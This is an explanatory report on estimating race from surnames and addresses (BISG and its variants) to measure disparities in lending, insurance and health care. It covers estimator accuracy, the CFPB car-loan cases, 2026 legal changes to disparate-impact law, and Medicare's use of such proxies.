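Fisher and colleagues, all affiliated with the company Stratyfy, proposed simpler estimators for lending. They regress loan approval on the race probabilities with no constant term, so the coefficient for each race is its estimated approval rate. A second version finds the approval rates that make the observed decisions most likely, which keeps the estimates between 0% and 100%.

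With BISG probabilities, these estimators assume that neither surname nor place affects approval among people of the same race, which is a stronger assumption than a partly pooled BIRDiE model makes. With two groups, the first version is the regression that Elzayn and colleagues use as their upper limit. If the auditor has only addresses, this regression gives 33.3 points in the lending example, far above the 18.4 points in the case where both race and neighbourhood matter.

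Fisher and colleagues suggest dropping the address when place affects the outcome directly. In the lending example, suppose X and Y are the only surnames and are equally common in A. Suppose also that the share of Black applicants named X is the same in both neighbourhoods, and so is the share of white applicants named X. Across the two neighbourhoods, 69.2% of applicants named X are Black, and the lender denies 23.5% of all applicants named X. For Y, the figures are 36.8% and 17.6%. Dividing the 6-point difference in denials by the 32.4-point difference in race gives the correct gap of 18.4 points.

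Using only surnames makes the estimate less precise. Surnames are weak evidence of whether someone is Black or white, so small chance differences between surnames can greatly change the result. The method also requires surnames to be unrelated to place within each race. Otherwise, the estimate will include the effect of place.

Fisher and colleagues ran a simulation in which living in one area directly raised or lowered an applicant's chance of approval. Once this effect reached about 30 percentage points, their regression was less accurate than the weighted and threshold estimators. They also cite simulations by Pace (2021), in which the regression was accurate when lenders based fees on race but materially biased when fees depended on neighbourhood income. Auditors looking for disparate impact often deal with the second kind of policy.

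They also tested the method on 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9% of the white rate, and the typical error in estimating this ratio fell from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. Two features of the test make the improvement look larger than a lender should expect:

- The public mortgage file has no surnames, so Fisher and colleagues generated them at random from each applicant's race. The surnames therefore satisfied the assumption by design.
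- The comparison changed two things at once. The 10.6-point error comes from the weighted estimator with the area's overall racial mix, and the 2.2-point error from the regression with a mix adjusted for applicants' incomes.

The income adjustment reduced the expected Hispanic share from 45.1% to 26.0%, closer to the actual 17.4% of applicants. But it also slightly lowered the expected Asian share, to 15.9%, although the actual share was 31.4%. The regression was even more accurate with the adjusted mix than with the applicants' true racial mix, so some of its errors probably cancelled out.

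### Using the outcome as evidence of race

An auditor who has self-reported race for some people can estimate how the outcome is related to race instead of assuming it. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, who use such data to estimate race separately for each outcome, calculate the denial rate for group r as

(D × share of denied applicants in r) ÷ (D × share of denied applicants in r + A × share of approved applicants in r)

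where D and A are the numbers denied and approved, and the shares are average race probabilities. The estimate is right if these averages match the true shares, a condition called mean consistency.

Ordinary race probabilities can be well calibrated overall and still fail this condition. When the true gap in the lending example is 18.4 points, 73% of the 40 denied applicants are Black, but their neighbourhood probabilities average only 65%. Among the 160 approved applicants, the true share is 44.3% and the average probability is 46.3%. The correct shares give the true Black denial rate, 0.73 × 40 ÷ (0.73 × 40 + 0.443 × 160), or 29.2%.

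One version of the method adds the outcome to BISG. In a sample of about 200,000 North Carolina voters, its estimates came close to the true party registration of each racial group. The other version feeds BISG's probabilities into a machine-learning model along with the outcome and other facts, such as income and loan amount. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested this version on about 1.5 million mortgage records from five eastern states. It estimated approval rates more accurately than neighbourhood probabilities did for all four racial groups. The weighted estimator did especially badly for Black and Hispanic applicants.

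These tests show what the method can do with plentiful data. The researchers trained it on self-reported race for 70% of the mortgage records and half of the voters, chosen at random. Anyone with that much information could calculate the disparity directly, without a proxy. A lender is more likely to have a few thousand answers from customers who chose to respond, and the tests do not show how well the method works in that case.

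### Uncertainty intervals

A confidence interval normally describes how much an estimate could vary by chance from one sample to another. It does not account for a wrong assumption. The North Carolina test had a million voters, which made sampling error negligible, so a conventional interval around the weighted estimate of 24.1 points would be very narrow and far below the true value of 54.6.

Analysts can still calculate sampling uncertainty for most of these methods. For the simpler BIRDiE models, they repeatedly draw a race for each person and then a set of outcome rates consistent with those races. The spread of the rates gives the interval. Kallus and colleagues put confidence intervals around each end of their range, so the widened range reflects both limited data and missing race.

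The race probabilities are also estimates, but their sampling error usually matters little. Fisher and colleagues cite simulations by Lu and others (2024), who measured this error by resampling the data and concluded that "bias, not variance, is likely the predominant source of error". An auditor therefore learns more by comparing results under different assumptions than by calculating a more precise interval under one of them.

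### Linking to records that hold self-reports

Researchers can avoid these assumptions about surnames and places by matching people to a file that contains their self-reported race. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez report that researchers have used voter rolls, census surveys and mortgage applications, and that one team linked mortgage applications to credit scores.

Linked samples can also be unrepresentative. A match to voter files finds only registered voters, and only in states that record race. A match to mortgage applications leaves out people who have never applied for a home loan, who are likely to be poorer. Matching also usually relies on names and addresses, so people who have recently moved or changed their surname are easier to miss.

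Access to linked data is often the bigger obstacle. Earlier researchers had linked tax data to self-reported race in census records, but Elzayn and colleagues write that legal and institutional constraints limited their ability to do the same for audits. They used the links they could make to test their assumptions and relied on the proxy for the national estimate. Even a partial match can show whether the outcome is related to race among people with the same proxy information.

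McCartan and colleagues recommend a small random survey for the same purpose. In the lending example, where half the applicants are Black, a survey of 2,000 would estimate the 18.4-point gap to within about 3.4 points, whereas unlimited records without race would only place it between −20 and +40 points. This assumes that everyone answers the question about race. Surveys also work poorly for rare events. With 2,000 randomly chosen taxpayers, the margin of error for the gap in tax audit rates would be more than a percentage point, about as large as the gap itself.

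## Proxies in lending and insurance oversight

The CFPB's best-known use of BISG was in car loans. When a buyer finances a car through a dealership, the dealer sends the application to one or more lenders. An interested lender replies with a "buy rate", the lowest interest rate it will accept given the buyer's credit. The dealer can charge a higher rate and keep much of the difference, known as the dealer markup.

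Congress had left most car dealers outside the CFPB's authority, so the bureau focused on the lenders. In a March 2013 bulletin, it warned that a lender could be liable under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if its markup policy led to higher rates for minority borrowers. It suggested that lenders limit dealers' discretion, monitor the results, or pay dealers a flat fee per loan.

### The car-loan cases

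In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice announced a settlement with Ally, one of the country's largest car lenders, which had let dealers add as much as 2.5 percentage points to the buy rate. The agencies calculated BISG probabilities for Ally's borrowers and used them in a statistical model of markups, without assigning anyone a race. They alleged that Black borrowers had paid markups 0.29 percentage points higher than white borrowers. On a five-year, $20,000 loan at about 5%, that difference adds roughly $160.

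Three similar settlements followed. The table gives the alleged gaps in markup from the agencies' orders and announcements.

| Lender | Date | Black–white gap | Hispanic–white gap | Asian–white gap | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | December 2013 | 0.29 points | 0.20 points | 0.22 points | $80 million |
| American Honda Finance | July 2015 | 0.36 points | 0.28 points | 0.25 points | $24 million |
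| Fifth Third Bank | September 2015 | 0.35 points | 0.36 points | – | $18 million |
| Toyota Motor Credit | February 2016 | 0.27 points | – | 0.18 points | Up to $21.9 million |

Ally also paid $18 million in penalties. The other three lenders paid no penalties, but they agreed to cap markups at 1.25 points on loans of up to five years and 1 point on longer ones. None of the four cases went to trial, so no court ruled on whether BISG was good enough to prove the alleged gaps.

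### Paying people whose race was inferred

Probabilities are enough to estimate a disparity, but a settlement administrator has to decide which people to pay. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2015 that Ally borrowers with at least a 95% probability of belonging to a minority group would get a check automatically unless they opted out. Those between 50% and 95% would have to return a form confirming their eligibility. In January 2016 the CFPB announced payments to about 301,000 people, who together held about 235,000 loans.

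CFPB's published test data, which include counts of Black mortgage applicants at each level of BISG probability, give an idea of how such a list can go wrong. A 50% cutoff would have reached only 60% of the applicants who said they were Black, and 27% of the people it reached would not have been Black. A form can remove many of the second group if people answer honestly, but it doesn't help Black borrowers who never receive one.

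Critics in Congress objected to both the payments and the bulletin. In November 2015 the House voted 332 to 96 to nullify the bulletin, but the Senate did not take up the bill. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published internal CFPB documents that month and argued that officials had known BISG was prone to error.

In December 2017 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the bulletin counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules by simple majority. The Senate voted to overturn it by 51 to 47 in April 2018 and the House by 234 to 175 in May, and President Trump signed the resolution on 21 May. The act bars the bureau from reissuing the guidance in substantially the same form. The resolution did not amend the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or forbid regulators to use proxies.

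### What the bureau's 2014 test measured

The CFPB published its validation in 2014, after the Ally settlement. The bureau started with 216,798 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which lenders had supplied names, addresses and reported race. It dropped 12% of them, nearly all because the applicant's surname was not in the census table. It also dropped such borrowers from its car-loan analyses, which probably removed a larger share of Hispanic and Asian borrowers than of white ones.

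Among the remaining 190,435 applicants, the BISG probability of being Black correlated at 0.70 with reported race, compared with 0.40 for surname alone and 0.58 for address alone. For Hispanic applicants, adding the address to the surname raised the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.81. BISG's concordance statistic for Black applicants was 0.95, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

The table uses the bureau's counts to compare adding up probabilities with labelling only the people above an 80% cutoff.

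| Group | Reported | Sum of probabilities | Error | Labelled at 80% | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | −4% | 143,432 | 88% | 97% |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | +20% | 5,210 | 39% | 89% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | +4% | 8,314 | 65% | 87% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | +11% | 7,411 | 73% | 85% |

Adding up probabilities gave far better totals for the three minority groups, but still overestimated the number of Black applicants by a fifth. The bureau thought this was probably because BISG starts from the whole population, in which 12% of adults were Black, while only about 6% of mortgage applicants were. Car buyers probably resemble the general population more than mortgage applicants do, so the overcount may have been smaller in the car-loan cases. The overcount matters for compensation because an estimate of total harm multiplies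 the gap by the number of people affected.

The validation's main weakness is that it tested BISG's estimates of race but not the gaps calculated from them. Mortgage files record whether the lender approved each application, so the bureau could have compared approval gaps using BISG with those using reported race, but it published no such comparison. It warned that cutoffs could make gaps look smaller, but Chen and colleagues found in a later mortgage study that cutoffs made the Black–white gap look larger.

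### The industry's critique

Baines and Courchane, economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates, published their critique in November 2014. The American Financial Services Association, a trade group that represents car lenders, paid for it. The two economists also tested BISG on mortgage applicants and found that an 80% probability cutoff correctly identified fewer than 25% of those who were Black.

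That figure is a low recall, though the bureau's own 39% at the same cutoff is hardly better. Low recall is a sound objection to labelling borrowers with a high cutoff, as some banks did, but a weaker objection to the Ally allegations, because the agencies had used the probabilities directly.

Their second argument was about what else explains markups. Baines and Courchane concluded that differences between local markets and types of loan, together with errors in the proxy, largely accounted for the gaps. Whether to adjust for such differences is partly a legal question, as an invented example with two dealers shows. Each sells the same number of cars through one lender:

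- Dealer X adds 1.5 points to every loan, and 80% of its customers are Black.
- Dealer Y adds 0.5 points to every loan, and 20% of its customers are Black.

Suppose a lender buys car loans from two dealers whose customers are all Black or white, and the Black customers are concentrated at the dealer with higher markups. Neither dealer treats Black and white customers differently, so an analyst who compares customers of the same dealer finds no gap. Across the lender's whole portfolio, however, Black borrowers pay an average markup of 1.3 points and white borrowers 0.7, a gap of 0.6. The CFPB held lenders responsible for the portfolio-wide gap, on the theory that their policy of allowing markups had caused it. Lenders objected that they should not be held responsible for where people choose to buy a car.

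The proxy can add further error. If the analyst knows only that X's customers have an 80% probability of being Black and Y's a 20% probability, a regression on those probabilities overstates the gap, as it did in the lending example. The estimate is 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67 points, nearly three times the true portfolio-wide gap. Real BISG probabilities also vary between customers of the same dealer, so the error would normally be much smaller.

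### Zhang's test and other evidence on car loans

Yan Zhang, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, used mortgage data to compare several proxies with borrowers' reported race. Her 2018 study tested how well the proxies classified individual borrowers and how well they measured gaps in loan pricing. Assigning each borrower the most likely race produced more accurate estimates of pricing gaps than the methods then in common use.

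This result supports the critics' suspicion that the bureau's approach could mismeasure a gap, but it does not show that most-likely labels are best for car loans. The accuracy of those labels depends on how two kinds of error offset each other, and mortgage prices and dealer markups depend on different things. In the small-business loans that Greenwald and colleagues studied, BISG underestimated the gap.

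Better evidence of a racial gap in car lending comes from *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, which did not need BISG. Butler, Mayer and Weston linked credit records to the race borrowers had reported on mortgage applications. They found that minority borrowers paid interest rates about 0.7 percentage points higher than white borrowers with similar credit, and defaulted less. Unexplained gaps in interest rates fell by nearly 60% during the enforcement campaign that began in 2013. The sample includes only people who had applied for a mortgage, and the study measures the whole interest rate instead of the markup, so it cannot confirm the 0.29-point markup gap alleged against Ally. But its results make it hard to argue that the racial gap in car lending was just an artifact of BISG.

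### How lenders test themselves

Many lenders run the same kind of analysis on their own loans, often through outside consultants. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, describes two such firms. BLDS analyses clients' credit policies and models for disparities, and SolasAI licenses software that does this for automated models.

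A typical test of a car or credit-card lender has four steps:

1. The analyst estimates each applicant's race probabilities from name and address.
2. A regression compares approvals or prices across groups, adjusting for factors such as credit score and loan size.
3. If there is a material gap, the analyst looks for the policy or the variable in the scoring model that produces it.
4. The lender looks for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a change that narrows the gap while still meeting the business need.

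The fourth step relies heavily on the proxy, because the lender chooses between models by comparing estimated gaps. In the earlier example, a lender denies 30% of applicants in neighbourhood A, which is mostly Black, and 10% in neighbourhood B, which is mostly white. Within each neighbourhood, Black and white applicants are denied at the same rate. The true gap is 12 points. Suppose an alternative model denies 20% of applicants in each neighbourhood, but its denial rate within each is 10 points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants.

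| | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 12 points | 6.4 points |
| Threshold estimator | 20 points | 0 |
| Weighted estimator | 12 points | 0 |

The alternative model is an improvement, but a lender using addresses as its proxy would wrongly conclude that it had eliminated the gap. Proxies based partly on addresses will tend to make models that remove differences between places look better than models that remove differences between neighbours.

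Lenders that test their own lending for disparities also take a legal risk, because they may have to disclose the results. Regulation B protects the results of some self-tests from disclosure, but only if the test creates information that the lender could not get from its loan files, such as by sending people posing as applicants to its branches. A BISG analysis of existing loans does not qualify, so many lenders commission one through their lawyers in the hope that attorney–client privilege will cover it.

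### The 2026 change to federal credit law

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule, effective 21 July, declaring that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The rule followed an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. The bureau received more than 60,000 comments on its proposal and adopted it with few changes, according to NCLC.

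The bureau based its decision on the wording of the credit act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, partly because its text refers to the consequences of an action. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a financial industry blog, welcomes the rule as a return to the credit act's text.

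NFHA argues that the Supreme Court used the same phrase, "on the basis of", when it recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971. But the phrase comes from the Court's opinion, not the employment statute, so the act's history supports the complaint better. A 1976 Senate report cited the 1971 decision as a model for credit, and the Federal Reserve Board wrote disparate impact into Regulation B the following year. Bills to limit the act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997, though Congress may have had other reasons for not passing them.

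Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI filed the first in Washington, DC, on 27 May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the last brief is due on 12 January 2027 and predicts that the losing side will appeal, perhaps as far as the Supreme Court. It says the Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

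The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Both suits also challenge the rule's new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the courts will decide for themselves what the act means.

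According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a second rule, issued on 1 May, removed loan prices, reasons for denial and detailed race categories from the information that lenders must report on small-business loans. Researchers will therefore have self-reported race for some business borrowers but will not be able to compare the prices they paid.

### Laws that still reach disparate impact

The Fair Housing Act still covers loans for buying, improving or repairing a home and loans secured by one, including home-equity loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but an agency cannot undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. Mortgage lenders already know the reported race of most applicants and need a proxy mainly for the rest. The federal change therefore matters most for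 car loans, credit cards and personal loans, where lenders depend almost entirely on proxies.

State law covers some of those loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a credit decision with a disparate impact may break state law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields.

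New Jersey went furthest. A rule that its Division on Civil Rights adopted in December 2025 sets out how disparate-impact claims work in home lending, employment and other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, summarises the association's objections:

- A person challenging a lender can rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants.
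- The challenger does not have to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful.
- In housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

If the association reads the rule correctly, a challenger could bring a claim without estimating any applicant's race, but a lender would have to estimate it to find out whether it was at risk. The association argues that the safest way to comply would be to consider race in lending, which federal law forbids. The suit's claims about the rule are one side's account.

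### What proxy testing is for now

A national lender still has reasons to test its car loans with BISG. A policy that is lawful under the new Regulation B may be unlawful in New Jersey or New York. Intentional discrimination, including the use of a neutral criterion chosen to stand in for race, remains illegal everywhere.

Suppose a car lender charges more in certain ZIP codes. If the choice of ZIP codes closely follows the racial makeup of the area and does little to predict default, an investigator will want to know who chose them and why. Statistics cannot prove intent, but they can help the investigator decide where to look. Investigators need to be careful with BISG here because it also uses location, so any pricing by ZIP code will be related to BISG probabilities. A check based on surnames alone keeps location out of the race estimates.

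A court could also restore the old rule. Borrowers have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the act protects lenders that relied in good faith on an official rule that a court later strikes down. That protection gives lenders less reason to test as a precaution against a reversal.

Demand for testing has already fallen, according to NFHA. The complaint alleges that clients of BLDS and SolasAI have cut their spending and that SolasAI had to delay raising capital. The firms must show such harm to sue, so they have a reason to claim it. The complaint also cites the CFPB's view that reducing the risk of disparate impact encourages lenders to treat people differently by race. A lender that accepts this view might see a BISG report itself as a liability, especially if the lender changed a model after reading it.

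### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

States regulate most insurance in the United States, and insurers seldom ask customers their race. Colorado's SB21-169, passed in 2021, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other characteristics. Such data can include credit histories, purchasing habits and social media activity.

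In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance published a draft rule on how life insurers should test for this. Unlike federal lending regulators, which never required a particular proxy, the division named one. Insurers would estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, which adds the first name to BISG, and then make two comparisons between white applicants and Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants:

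- For approvals, a gap would trigger further testing if it was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points.
- For prices, it would do so if the premium per $1,000 of cover was significantly higher than for white customers and the difference was at least 5%.

The insurer would adjust both comparisons for a short list of factors, such as age, sex, tobacco use and type of policy. If a result crossed a threshold, the insurer would have to examine its outside data variable by variable to find what was producing the gap. Crossing a threshold would not by itself mean the insurer had broken the law.

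An insurer's size affects which of the two conditions decides whether it passes. Suppose an insurer has 2,000 applicants, 200 of them Black, and approves about 80% overall. Even with everyone's race known, a gap of 5 points would not be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, so the insurer would pass. For an insurer with 100,000 applicants and the same racial mix, a gap of 1 point would be significant, so the result would depend on the 5-point minimum.

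Errors in the proxy can move an insurer above or below the threshold. If an insurer's labels were as precise as BIFSG's in North Carolina, 74% for Black voters and 86% for white voters, random errors between those two groups would shrink a true approval gap of 8 points to 4.8. But in the North Carolina car-insurance data, errors linked to neighbourhood made the Black–white premium gap 29% too large. An error of that size would turn a true 4% price difference into 5.2%. A fixed threshold makes sense only if the regulator knows roughly how far off the proxy is for life-insurance applicants, and the draft did not require insurers to check the proxy against self-reported race.

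The testing draft was still not final in October 2025, when Colorado extended a separate rule from life insurance to car and health insurance. That rule covers how insurers oversee their data and models. It requires them to document and manage the risk of discrimination, but it does not set the draft's numerical thresholds.

### New York's Circular Letter No. 7

New York's Department of Financial Services took a more flexible approach in Circular Letter No. 7, issued on 11 July 2024. The letter is guidance on existing insurance and civil rights law, and it covers underwriting and pricing across all kinds of insurance. It asks insurers that use outside consumer data or artificial intelligence to work through three questions:

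1. Does the practice have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group?
2. If so, is there a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for it?
3. If there is, could another variable or method meet the same business need with less effect on that group?

The letter does not require insurers to collect data on customers' race. They can use data they already have or infer membership of protected groups with accepted statistical methods, and the department does not require a particular method. The letter suggests several measures of disparity, including the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by another's. If an insurer approves 72% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.90.

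New York set no ratio or percentage at which a gap becomes disproportionate. An insurer therefore can't pass merely by keeping its gap just below a threshold, as it could under Colorado's draft. But each insurer has to choose its own proxy, measure and cutoff, so two insurers with identical customers and prices could reach opposite conclusions.

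## Proxies in health care

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, records the race of nearly all its members. But many of these records are wrong, especially for Hispanic, Asian and Native American people. Unlike a car lender, Medicare can start from a recorded race and use names and addresses to correct it.

### Gaps in health records

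Medicare's race codes come from the Social Security Administration, which used to ask people their race when they applied for a Social Security card. Before 1980, applicants could choose only White, Black or Other. The agency then added categories for Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, and Native American people. It stopped routinely asking about race in 1989, when parents began getting Social Security numbers for newborns as they registered the birth.

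Most people now in Medicare applied for a Social Security card when the form offered only three choices for race. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's June 2022 report, *Inaccuracies in Medicare’s Race and Ethnicity Data*, 3% of people in Medicare were recorded as Hispanic in Social Security's data and 2.5% as Asian or Pacific Islander. These groups made up about 8% and 5.1% of the population over 65.

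The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, partly corrects the codes with an algorithm from the research institute RTI. The algorithm uses surname lists, residence in Puerto Rico or Hawaii, and requests for material in Spanish. It raises the share of members recorded as Hispanic to 8.7%, so about two-thirds of those members have that label because of the algorithm.

The inspector general checked the corrected file against the race that nursing-home residents had reported. The table restates the error rates as precision and recall.

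| Group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 72% | 87% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 83% | 76% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 54% | 65% |

These rates imply that the file overcounts Hispanic residents by about a fifth, whereas the original codes missed most of them. The benchmark is also flawed, because a caregiver or clinician answers for residents who cannot, and nursing-home residents are not typical of Medicare members.

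Other programmes more often have no record of a person's race. About a third of applicants to the health insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act skip the race questions, according to the research organisation RAND. The *Race and Ethnicity Stratification Resource Guide* (2026) cites a 2016 analysis in which only 21 states had race data for more than 90% of enrollees in Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. The guide's publisher, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), is a nonprofit that sets the quality measures most US health plans report.

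### How Medicare's version of BISG works

Medicare Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (MBISG) starts with the usual BISG probabilities, based on surname and census block group. It adds the member's race code on file, first name, demographic details, type of coverage and any use of the Indian Health Service, which serves Native Americans. A regression fitted to self-reported race determines the weight of each input.

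The old codes are much better evidence for some groups than for others. As a simplified example with invented rates, suppose a member's name and address give a 40% chance of being Black and a 60% chance of being white, and the code on file is Black. If 95% of Black members and 1% of white members have that code, the chance that the member is Black rises to 98%.

Suppose another member's name and address make them equally likely to be Hispanic or white, and their code is White. If half of Hispanic members and 98% of white members have that code, the chance that this member is Hispanic falls only from 50% to 34%. The name and address still matter a great deal because so many Hispanic members have the wrong code.

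Its developers tested MBISG 2.0 on 284,627 people who had reported their race in Medicare's 2014 patient survey. The estimates correlated with the survey answers at 0.88 to 0.95 for Hispanic, white, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander members. Version 2.0 removed only 9% of the first version's remaining error for Black members, compared with 25–39% for the other three groups, probably because the old code already identified most Black members.

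The Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Medicare Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (MBISG) File User Guide* (2026) gives concordance statistics for the current version, 2.1.2:

| Group | Concordance statistic | Advice to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Asian American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.99 | Suitable for group comparisons |
| Black | 0.99 | Suitable for group comparisons |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | Suitable for group comparisons |
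| White | 0.97 | Suitable for group comparisons |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.84 | Use with caution, ideally with an effective sample of at least 300 |
| Multiracial | – | Draw no conclusions from the estimate |

Very few people get "multiracial" as their most likely group, and CMS assigns those who do to their second most likely group instead. The single-choice codes on file can't identify multiracial people either, because they have never allowed anyone to report two races.

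MBISG assigns nine in ten members a probability above 90% for one racial or ethnic group, which leaves less room for the errors that affect the weighted estimator. Suppose a group's screening rate is 10 points below everyone else's, and the gap doesn't vary with people's names, addresses or other proxy information. With calibrated probabilities, the weighted estimator recovers a share of the gap equal to the square of the correlation between the estimates and actual race. The estimated gap would be 7.7 to 9.0 points at MBISG 2.0's correlations, and 4.9 points at 0.70, the correlation the CFPB found for Black mortgage applicants using ordinary BISG.

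MBISG's accuracy therefore says little about how well BISG works for a lender or a health plan with no race codes to start from.

### Measuring the quality of care

CMS has used MBISG mainly to compare care in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare coverage. The comparisons cover clinical measures, such as whether people with diabetes get recommended tests. In CMS's 2024 report, Native American and Black members scored below average on diabetes care. Black members also scored below average on behavioural health, cardiovascular care and care coordination, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS releases report on Medicare Advantage coverage disparities* (2024). Results for Hispanic, Asian American, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander members were mixed.

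The Native American result needs the most careful interpretation because it depends on the weakest estimates CMS uses, whose errors could make the shortfall look smaller or larger than it is.

CMS asked an expert panel about using MBISG to compare hospital readmissions. Marc Elliott of RAND, one of BISG's creators, argued to the panel that CMS could not have documented poor care for Hispanic members with the old codes (Yale CORE, *Summary of TEP Evaluation*, 2022).

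Some insurers tie payments to such comparisons. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts planned to pay physician groups for improving equity, and measured their performance with a mix of self-reported and estimated race. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care*, a study of costs from 2018 to 2022, shows that the insurer had self-reports for only 19% of members in the study and estimated race for the other 81% from names, addresses and other records, including the state's vaccine registry.

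*Launching Financial Incentives for Physician Groups to Improve Equity of Care* describes a physician group that compared the insurer's estimates with its own patients' self-reports. Someone from the group said the two did not match for 20–30% of Hispanic patients and 49% of Black patients. These were rough figures from preliminary data, but the group expected to have to track its performance twice, once using the estimates and once using the self-reports.

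RAND researchers have argued that uncertainty about one person has "limited impact" on a provider's payment once the data are aggregated, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Excluding race and ethnicity data makes algorithm bias worse*. This is true of errors that cancel out. But BISG-type estimates tend to miss Black patients who live in white neighbourhoods, so the argument applies less well to a physician group whose Black patients mostly live in such areas.

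### COVID-19 cases with no race recorded

In January 2022, 35% of the COVID-19 cases reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had no race or ethnicity recorded, according to *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity*. Analysts often drop such cases, which understates the gap in case rates between groups even if the dropped cases are a random sample.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases per 100,000 Black residents and 500 per 100,000 white residents. Dropping 35% of the cases in each group lowers the rates to 650 and 325, so the gap shrinks from 500 to 325. The Black rate is still twice the white one, so a study that reported only the ratio would not show the problem.

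Labgold and colleagues used surnames and addresses to estimate missing race data for cases in one urban county, then adjusted the results for the errors they expected. According to the ARCS Foundation, which supports scientists in training, the gaps in reported case rates between white residents and other groups were 30–60% larger than when cases with missing race were left out. Adding those cases back could by itself account for much of the increase. But the gap grew about twice as much for Hispanic residents as for Black residents, so the cases with missing race were probably not a random sample.

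People who skip questions about race and ethnicity can also differ from those who answer. *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation* examined people who bought insurance through HealthCare.gov between 2015 and 2021. It filled gaps with answers the same people had given in other years, then used names and addresses for the rest. The people with no race on file were disproportionately Black and Hispanic, so counts based only on completed forms would have understated both groups' enrolment.

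### Whom to call about a screening

The MBISG guide calls the estimates "unsuitable for making statements about the race and ethnicity of individual Medicare beneficiaries". NCQA likewise accepts estimated race for measuring disparities across a plan's members but considers it inappropriate for decisions about one member's care, where a doctor can ask the patient directly.

Outreach is a harder case. Colorectal cancer is 20% more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, its death rate is 40% higher, and differences in screening may account for almost half of the disparity, according to NCQA. Suppose a plan has 10,000 members overdue for screening, 2,000 of them Black, but doesn't know anyone's race and can call only 1,000 people. Should it call the people a proxy labels Black?

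If the labels are as good as BIFSG's were in North Carolina, with 74% precision and 65% recall, about 740 of the 1,000 calls would reach Black members, compared with about 200 if members were called at random. A mistaken call does little harm, because everyone on the list is overdue and the caller need not mention race. The usual objection to labeling individuals, that a wrong guess hurts the person, is therefore weaker here than in lending or treatment.

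The larger harm is to people who get no call. The proxy would miss 700 of the 2,000 Black members, and those it missed would disproportionately live in mixed or mostly white areas. Overdue members of other groups would also be much less likely to get a call, whatever their risk of cancer.

Using the same proxy to judge the campaign would exaggerate its success. Suppose 30% of the people called get screened. The calls would raise the screening rate by 11.1 points among the 2,000 overdue Black members and by 1.0 point among the others, narrowing the gap by 10.1 points. But the proxy labels only about 1,757 people Black, and all 300 newly screened people are among them, so the gap measured with these labels would appear to narrow by 17.1 points.

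A health plan would do better to choose which members to call using facts it has on record, such as how long they are overdue for screening and whether their clinic has a low screening rate. It could use estimated race to find the clinics or areas where the gap is largest, which is closer to the community-level use that the National Quality Forum, a standards body, supports. Callers could also ask members their race, giving the plan self-reported data for evaluating the campaign.

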